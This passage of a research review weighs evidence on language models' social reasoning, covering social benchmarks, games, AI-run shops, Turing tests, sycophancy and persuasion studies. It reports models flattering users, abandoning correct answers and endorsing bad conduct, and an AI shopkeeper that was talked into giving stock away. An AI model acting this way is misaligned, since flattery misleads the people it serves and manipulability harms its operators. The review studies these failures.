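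The communication result rests on only 12 items, spread over six narrower skills. On the items about keeping up a conversation over several turns, Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right and Qwen3.6-Plus got everything wrong. Twelve items are too few to conclude much about models in general, and actual conversations are better evidence.

All three studies base their answer keys at least partly on experts' opinions. Experts can see things that most people miss, so this is better than counting votes. But psychologists and managers have written a great deal about how to handle a colleague who steals ideas, and a model has probably read far more of it than any participant. It may know the recommended answer as a student knows a textbook. One could reply that knowing good advice is useful, and that textbook knowledge helps in law and medicine exams too. But a written test can't show whether the model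 would recognise that Michael's superior is the colleague's best friend.

### Predicting people in general

If a test takes the average opinion as its correct answer, a system trained on the writing of millions has a more basic advantage. Suppose that people rate how acceptable it is to eat a sandwich in a library, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that their ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then:

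typical distance of one person's rating from the average ≈ 0.8 × σ

typical distance for the mean of n people's ratings ≈ 0.8 × σ / √n

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, one person typically misses the average by 16 points. A system that reproduces the mean answer of 100 independent people typically misses it by 1.6 points, which is closer than almost any individual gets.

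In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday scenarios were. GPT-4.5's ratings were closer to the human average than any participant's. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of people, and GPT-5 closer than 97.8%.

The result is still evidence of a real ability, since knowing what most people consider acceptable is part of social cognition. Anyone who knew this as well as GPT-4.5 would rarely offend people by accident. But the result doesn't show that the model understands people better than every participant does. The participants differed from the average mostly because people ordinarily disagree about what is acceptable.

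Unlike most of the other criticisms, the one about consensus scoring applies much more to social tests than to mathematics or science tests, where the right answer doesn't depend on majority opinion. Consensus scoring will therefore tend to make models look better at social reasoning than they would on a test whose answers were established independently.

Experiments offer a way round this, because a forecast can be checked against what participants did or said. Ashokkumar and colleagues had language models forecast the results of social science experiments, in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. In a 2024 working paper on the project, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects across 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation was about as high for experiments that were still unpublished and so couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data.

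That is strong evidence that a model can anticipate how a population will react to a message it has never seen. But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right. If three messages shift opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, forecasts of 4, 8 and 12 would correlate perfectly with the results. The forecasts also concern the average response of large groups, where individual differences cancel out, while a friend or a negotiator has to predict how one person will respond. To find out whether this ability to forecast is specifically social, researchers would need to have the same models and people forecast experiments on something else, such as plants or materials.

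## Do models act as well in conversation as they answer test questions?

Language models usually do worse at handling a social situation than at answering questions about one, especially when people's interests conflict. Part of the gap comes from how models tend to behave rather than how well they can reason. The gap counts against the claim that models are unusually good at social reasoning only if it is larger than the same gap in other kinds of work, and there is little evidence on whether it is.

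In the emotional intelligence item about Michael, whose colleague stole his idea, the best answer was to talk to his superior. The item ends there, but suppose he does and the superior replies that the colleague presented the idea back in March. Michael could show his old emails, which might win him the credit but start a feud, or he could let it go. He has to weigh these conflicting goals without a list of options, and what he says will affect how the superior responds.

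### Knowing the right remark and reaching the goal

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities in the same 19 models. Screenwriters wrote 153 stories in which the model plays the main character. At each of five or six turning points, the model chooses what to say, usually from two options, and its choice determines what happens next. It succeeds if the character reaches a goal, such as escaping a bully. In a separate task, the model picks the remark that shows a particular skill, such as persuasion, from several plausible ones. The researchers also gave 20 graduate students samples of both tasks.

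| | People (average) | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right remark (Chinese) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Picks the right remark (English) | 79.1% | 75.5% |
| Reaches the goal (Chinese) | 61.8% | 47.1% |
| Reaches the goal (English) | 55.2% | 45.7% |

The best models scored within four points of people at recognising a skill, but at reaching the goal they scored about 15 points lower than people in Chinese and 9 points lower in English.

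The size of the gap depends on the goal. In the Chinese stories about cooperation, the best model reached the goal 58% of the time and people 60%. People led by 55% to 32% when the goal was to beat a competitor, and by 51% to 30% when it harmed someone else's interests. In stories where people succeeded and models failed, Chen and colleagues found that the models tended to make friendly remarks even when these led to failure. A model might recognise that a threat would work and still not make one, so the scores partly measure how models tend to act rather than what they can do.

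Niceness can't explain the whole gap, because people also scored higher than the models across all the stories with cooperative or helpful goals, including negotiation and helping others. The difference was about 11 points in Chinese and 7 in English. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they only had to choose between prepared remarks, which is easier than writing their own.

### Models writing their own replies

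*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write their own replies in 5,702 scenarios. In one, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets his old colleague Jamie for coffee. Jamie's department is losing people, and he mentions answering emails at 2 a.m. The model, playing Alex, first writes down what it infers about the characters' feelings, wishes and beliefs, and then what Alex says or does.

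Two unnamed models respond to the same scenario. At least three trained annotators then decide independently which did better, or whether both were good or both poor, and the majority verdict counts. Each pair of models met 50 to 80 times, and the annotators cast 17,676 votes in all. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another:

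expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, with two Chinese models close behind. No people competed, so the ratings only compare the models with each other and don't show whether any of them is good.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations much better than they act in them. They base this on the comments annotators wrote to explain their votes. Six of the ten most common themes were about behaviour, such as whether a reply calmed a conflict, and most of the comments on these themes were negative. But annotators may write more about behaviour because they care more about it. Their comments on how models reasoned about mental states were also mostly negative, so the study doesn't establish that the models' understanding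 was good.

Another of the study's results suggests that understanding is a problem too. When the researchers asked four models to judge 152 of the contests, the models agreed with the experts' verdicts 43–45% of the time, compared with 84% for a human annotator. Deciding which of two replies is better is a question about a described situation, so by the study's conclusion the models should have been fairly good at it.

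Each contest also ends after a single reply, so Jamie never answers. Annotators won't mark down a reply that would have led to an argument two turns later unless they foresee the argument. A language model wrote the scenarios, and real quarrels may be messier.

### A robot in somebody else's house

In *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the other people do react. A model controls a simulated household robot that can speak, walk, fetch things and hand them over, while another language model plays the residents. In one episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot has to move the cup, because she could still reach it if the robot only refused.

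The benchmark has 750 scored episodes spread over six simulated weeks. Three weeks take place in ordinary households, and the others concentrate on groups, safety and family customs. These are the results for five of the models:

| | Success, all six weeks | Success, group week | Attempted an appropriate response, group week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76% | 62% | 82% |
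| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 71% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 77% | 90% |

Every model did worst in the group week, though for GPT-6 Astra the margin was only one episode. In that week's episodes, people know different things or want conflicting things. For example, two housemates plan to hide a surprise present from a third, so the robot has to keep track of who knows about it.

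The group week is partly difficult by design. Kim and colleagues created it because early tests had shown that models struggled with requests affecting several people, and they chose demanding skills for it. But models were also relatively weak at the same skills in the ordinary households, where the best models from six developers averaged 66% on theory of mind, compared with 87% on remembering residents' preferences and routines. Both kinds of episode require memory, so the models seem to have more trouble working out who knows what than recalling what happened. Nobody tested people on the episodes, however, and the theory-of-mind ones may be harder for anyone.

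A robot can fail because it chooses the wrong action or because it carries out the right one badly. To separate the two, the researchers had a language model judge whether the robot attempted an appropriate response, regardless of whether it worked. They conclude that success follows reasoning more closely than execution. That describes the differences between models, but most of one model's failures can still come from poor execution. In the group week, GPT-6 Astra attempted an appropriate response in 90 of the 100 episodes and succeeded in 77, so at least 13 of its 23 failures came after it had chosen an appropriate response.

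Newer models are much better at carrying out the responses they choose. Over all six weeks, GPT-4o attempted an appropriate response in 53% of episodes but succeeded in only 24%, while GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 89% and succeeded in 84%. Some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with understanding people. It often wrote a reply without using the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing.

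The software around a model also affects how well it acts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46% of the ordinary household episodes with a minimal set of controls and 67% when its commands were better organised and described. Adding searchable memory and clearer instructions raised this to almost 80%. A poor score for acting may therefore reflect awkward controls as much as poor social judgment.

### Games and bargaining

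Games show more directly whether a model uses what it has worked out about another player. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and four other models played ten-round games in which two players each chose between two options. The models did well when self-interest was enough and worse when the players had to coordinate.

One of the coordination games is traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In each cell, GPT-4's points come first:

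| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People often solve this by taking turns. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, but GPT-4 picked football every time. Over ten rounds, that cost it 35 points:

always football: (5 × 10) + (5 × 0) = 50

taking turns: (5 × 10) + (5 × 7) = 85

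GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, yet it still picked football. When they had it make a prediction and work through the outcomes before each choice, it began taking turns. This resembles the failure with Mary and the mouldy Pringles, where the models correctly identified what she believed but didn't use it.

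The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted their moves before choosing its own, people coordinated with it more often and were more likely to think it was human.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When a partner betrayed GPT-4 once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Betrayal earned it more points in each of those rounds, so its play was unforgiving but not a reasoning error. GPT-4 did start to forgive when researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

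GPT-4 is now an old model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have become more alike in competitive play, but that models from different companies and generations still differ in how they cooperate.

The board game Diplomacy is a richer test, because players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022, Meta reported that its Cicero system had scored more than twice its human opponents' average over 40 online games. But Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program that chose its moves, so its success isn't good evidence that a language model alone can outmanoeuvre people.

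Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how Claude models bargain over real belongings. The models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated with each other on the employees' behalf. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking back with anyone. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which suggests that it was better at predicting what he would like than what he needed.

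In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave about half of the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with Haiku apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

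The trial shows that a more capable model can bargain better, which we would expect whether or not models have a special social talent. It doesn't show how either model would do against a person.

### Shopkeepers who can't say no

Models have struggled when people try to take advantage of them. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius praised the point. But Anthropic reports that Claudius didn't reliably learn from such mistakes.

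Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another AI model as Claudius's manager. Claudius became much better at finding suppliers, setting profitable prices and completing ordinary sales, but people could still fool it. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The AI manager helped little, as it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

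The Wall Street Journal's newsroom then tried the shop. According to a reporter's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes".

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because training models to be helpful led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, these were failures of propensity, like many of those in the branching stories. This plausibly explains the discounts, but believing an unsupported claim about a vote looks more like poor judgment than kindness.

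The trials had no human shopkeeper for comparison. Few new shop assistants face months of customers inventing ways to trick them, and some who did would surely give in. Still, the second phase suggests a particular weakness in resisting tricks, because the shop got better at routine business but remained vulnerable to manipulation.

Other failures in these trials, such as lapses of memory, have little to do with people. Luna, a Claude-based manager at a San Francisco shop, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. But Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

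### What does passing for human show?

Models have done much better at imitating people in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange text messages with two hidden partners at once, a person and a machine. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

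The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. This is how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three out of four games. In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, its successor GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games and Llama won 56%. The extra time therefore didn't help interrogators tell the models from people.

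Both versions of the instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Working out how to seem human to a stranger is a social problem, and GPT-4.5 didn't solve it well without the persona. The human players got no such coaching and might have done better with it.

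The conversations also tested a fairly narrow set of skills. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style, such as a typo, as the reason for their verdict. Matching a stranger's tone over many messages is a social skill, and models showed it in live exchanges with people, so the result is better evidence than another questionnaire would be. But imitating a shy teenager doesn't require settling a dispute or noticing a lie, and 15 minutes is too short to show whether a model could maintain a friendship.

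ELIZA follows simple rules and can't reason about anyone's beliefs, yet interrogators judged it, rather than a real person, to be the human in 23% of games. Some explained that an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators compared their partners with their own idea of how people and machines behave, so a machine can win either by understanding people or by defying their expectations of AI.

### Is the gap specific to dealing with people?

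Knowing what to do is easier than doing it in most kinds of work. To count against disproportionate social strength, the social gap has to be larger than the others:

extra social gap = (social answering − social acting) − (other answering − other acting)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about negotiation correctly but reaches its goal in only 60% of negotiations. If it also answers 90% of questions about bookkeeping correctly but completes only 60% of real accounts correctly, the gap is 30 points in both cases. The negotiation result would then show that the model is worse at acting than at answering questions, but not that the gap is larger when it acts with people.

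None of these studies measured all four quantities. The household robot tests allow a partial comparison, because the safety week included hazards such as electrical appliances in water and broken glass on a counter. Models sometimes failed to act on these dangers, although they would very probably identify them if asked. The six most recent commercial models averaged 79% in the safety week and 68% in the group week. Groups may therefore be the harder problem, but the safety episodes also involve people, and the researchers designed the group week around a known weakness.

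Models also struggle to run businesses when they have little contact with customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models try to make a profit from their own business ideas. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules barred them from approaching strangers to sell things. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales.

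These models can give sensible advice about starting a business, so the gap between answering and acting probably extends beyond social situations. But the trial lasted only from Monday to Thursday, and a person with so little time to find customers might well have lost money too.

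## Is flattery a social skill or a by-product of training?

Language models validate people much more often than other people do, and users tend to like it. Most of the evidence suggests that this is a by-product of training that rewards agreement in general, rather than a social skill. Models adjust their flattery to some cues about the user, though mostly obvious ones. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether they can judge whom to flatter and when.

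Sycophancy includes several behaviours. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it, praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

Early research on sycophancy concentrated on factual answers and feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the models often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The models also gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

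*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied social sycophancy, its term for protecting the user's self-image too much. For example, one user had been misleading their girlfriend of two years by pretending to be unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the pretence seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

A model that is prone to one kind of sycophancy isn't necessarily prone to others. In this study, GPT-4o had high rates of social sycophancy and Google's Gemini had the lowest, while an earlier study of factual sycophancy found the reverse. Larger models weren't consistently more or less sycophantic than smaller ones from the same family. If flattery were a single skill that improved with general ability, we would expect a more regular pattern.

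### How training rewards agreement

In preference training, developers often use people's choices between answers to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. They adjust the scores so that this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Now suppose that two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives:

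rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Agreement alone now adds 0.41 to the reward, so an answer that agrees will score higher than a better answer that doesn't if the difference in quality is worth less than 0.41.

Reinforcement learning can then turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and the answers are otherwise equal, the model does best when:

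new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × exp(0.41 / β)

If a model used to agree half the time, its odds of agreeing start at 1 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 60 to 1, so the model agrees about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the other answer 40% of the time.

The 60% in this example is close to what some real data show. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how far answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The last two columns apply the formula to their figures after leaving out the ties:

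| | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Agreed more, without ties | Implied extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 0.10 |

The implied rewards are only rough estimates, because the answers also differed in quality and the user was often right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred less agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether raters prefer flattery depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

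Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Their tests of Claude 2 showed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI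 had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects".

AI judges can reward agreement as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small model using criteria for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it.

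### Does warmth make models less accurate?

Sycophancy can also increase without anyone rewarding it. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style, while trying to keep their content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

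The warm models' extra errors were more common when the user seemed vulnerable or was mistaken. Their error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees, although a tactful person could have comforted the user without agreeing.

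The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra errors weren't simply an effect of further training. The warm models mostly scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Training for warmth apparently left most of their factual knowledge intact but made them less likely to use it to contradict someone.

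Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link between warmth and sycophancy comes from human writing, in which people who sound warm also tend not to contradict each other. If so, a model trained to sound warm may also pick up the habit of giving way. Some sycophancy would then be a by-product of learning from human writing, and a model could show it without understanding when giving way is a good idea.

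### How much more do models flatter than people do?

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human answers to 3,027 requests for advice:

| Share of answers that | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings or perspective | 22% | 72% |
| Avoid giving clear guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accept the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% |

These gaps are very large, but the human answers came from sources such as Reddit and advice columns, where people may be blunter than they would be with a friend. Some of the validation is also harmless. One woman with a baby asked how to make friends more confidently. A human answer suggested a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek first reassured her that her feelings were normal. This counts as sycophantic in the study, although many people would call it polite.

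*FIGS* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a test that separates warmth from sycophancy. The tested replies included deliberately cold ones from GPT-5.6-Luna, designed to score as low as possible on the three measures in the table. These replies passed as non-sycophantic, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings to an appropriate degree. A model can therefore score low on the older measures because it is cold rather than because it is good at judging when to be supportive.

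Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked more narrowly at whether models endorse what the user did or plans to do. They report that, on average, the models did so 49% more often than people. On general advice questions, people did so 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. These rates leave out replies that took no explicit position, so only about 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies counted.

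The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, so they were far more lenient than the forum. The comparison figure for people is 0% only because of how the posts were chosen, so it doesn't show how often people excuse bad behaviour.

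Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to tempt them into agreeing, and counted agreement only when the user needed correcting or at least some resistance. When the models had no information about the user, their rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. No people answered the same messages, so we can't tell which of these rates are higher than a person's.

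These figures may also differ from what users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy differs between chat apps and the programming interfaces that researchers often use to test models. Companies commonly tune the apps to be warm and supportive.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and the others got one that criticised them.

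Participants with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute and read a single reply. Flattery had larger effects here, raising participants' sense of being in the right by 43–62% and lowering their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. These effects were about the same size whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

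The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. It also isn't surprising that people would rather return to a chatbot that supports them than to one that condemns them. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

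The experiments also measured people's intentions after one session, so they can't show whether people actually apologised less, or whether flattery makes them attached to a chatbot over months.

### Would a skilled flatterer agree with everyone?

The best argument that flattery is a skill is that users like it, trust it and want more of it. A person who had this effect on strangers would seem charming. Agreeing with nearly everyone might even be a sensible strategy for a model that has no information about the user beyond one message, because most people would rather hear that they are right.

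But the experiments also show that flattery needs little understanding of the person being flattered. In the two experiments with written disputes, the flattering replies won participants' trust even though they were prepared in advance and many participants read the same one. In the live conversations, the chatbot was instructed to treat every user as justified.

Skilled flattery is selective. A good flatterer knows that one colleague enjoys praise and another finds it suspicious, and may criticise a friend's job application because the friend needs the job. To test for this skill, researchers could show a model the same weak poem from different users, with hints about who wants praise and who wants honest criticism. They could then measure:

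selectivity = flattery of users who want it − flattery of users who don't

A model that praises the poem for 90% of each group has a selectivity of zero. A model that praises it for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second has a selectivity of 60 points. The second model flatters less overall but is much better at telling the two groups apart.

The researchers should also vary the model's goal. If it has to please the user now, it should praise the poem for users who want praise. If it has to help the user win a poetry prize, it should point out the faults to everyone, though perhaps more gently to some. The hints need to be indirect, because a model that is told outright what the user wants to hear doesn't have to infer it.

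No study seems to have done all this, but several come close. In Sharma and colleagues' study, models changed their feedback to suit what users said they liked. This is a kind of adaptation, but it only required repeating an opinion the user had just stated.

The closest test is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. We would expect this from models that can tell who wants agreement. However, the messages were written separately and made different claims, so the writers' attitudes may not explain the whole difference.

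The researchers also placed a one-paragraph description of a user before each message. When it described the person the message was written for, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. A description of somebody else made little difference. The models were therefore responding to whether the description fitted the message, not merely to having personal information.

This still isn't clear evidence of skill. The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person, so the matching description may have made the claim more believable. They also didn't check whether the person described would have welcomed agreement. The increase was about the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones, whereas a good adviser might become more careful as the stakes rise. Earlier conversations with a different person also increased agreement slightly, which suggests some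 of the effect comes from personal talk in general.

The differences between models don't fit the skill explanation well either. The description raised agreement by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini, a small, older model, but by only 0.3 points in the much more capable Claude 4.6 Opus. If the increase came from understanding the user, we would expect it to be larger in the more capable model, unless training had suppressed the effect.

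*ELEPHANT* also suggests that models are poor at flattering selectively. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes from Reddit and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. On average, the 11 models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of the disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

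The paper takes this to mean that models side with whoever is speaking. But a model that always gave the same verdict, regardless of who was speaking, would produce the same result. The researchers also assumed that people would support only one side, but didn't test anyone on the rewritten posts. People who read only the wrongdoer's version might well believe it.

The other, more direct result is that models told to be less validating stopped validating anyone, even when validation was appropriate. When the researchers added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models applied the instruction to nearly all the messages or to almost none. A skilled flatterer or friend should be able to tell when validation is appropriate. The test used older models, though, and newer ones may do better.

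### What can flattery reveal about ability?

A model's tendency to flatter people can change quickly while its abilities stay much the same. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after one update and less so when OpenAI withdrew that update, but its understanding of people is unlikely to have improved and then worsened within a few days. Similarly, the warm models agreed with more false beliefs but kept most of their knowledge.

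A low rate of flattery is equally poor evidence that a model can't tell what a user would like to hear. To find out whether Claude 4.6 Opus can, researchers would have to ask it to please a particular person and have that person judge how well it did.

Flattery is evidence of social ability only when it depends on something the model had to infer about the listener and a simple rule such as "agree with the user" couldn't explain it. The results on users' openness and personal descriptions are weak evidence of this kind of flattery. Even highly selective flattery wouldn't show that models are better at social reasoning than at other skills, because the same model might be just as good at adapting a repair plan to an unfamiliar engine.

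## Are models persuasive because they understand people?

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). This is an unusually clear statement of the idea that AI's social skills will outpace its other skills.

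Language models can now persuade strangers by text better than expert humans can. They seem to do it mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly. There is much less evidence that they do it by working out what a particular listener knows and wants.

### Debaters, fundraisers and real money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against people with proven persuasive skill. Participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unpolitical, so that:

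persuasive effect = average final agreement − average final agreement in the control group

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had an effect of about 13 points. They beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top 10% of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
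| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 were then coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each individual was, and nobody's estimate exceeded the models' average.

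In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21p more than the control group. Those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7p more than the control group, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

These are strong opponents, but text chat may not be their best medium. Debaters train to win over judges with speeches, and the ones in this study got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the coaching. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type every message. The researchers also told the models to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, while the human experts chose their own. None of the groups was made up of experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and nobody was talking to a friend.

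### Why did earlier studies disagree?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between models and people. They measured it with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average effect of AI − average effect of people) / standard deviation

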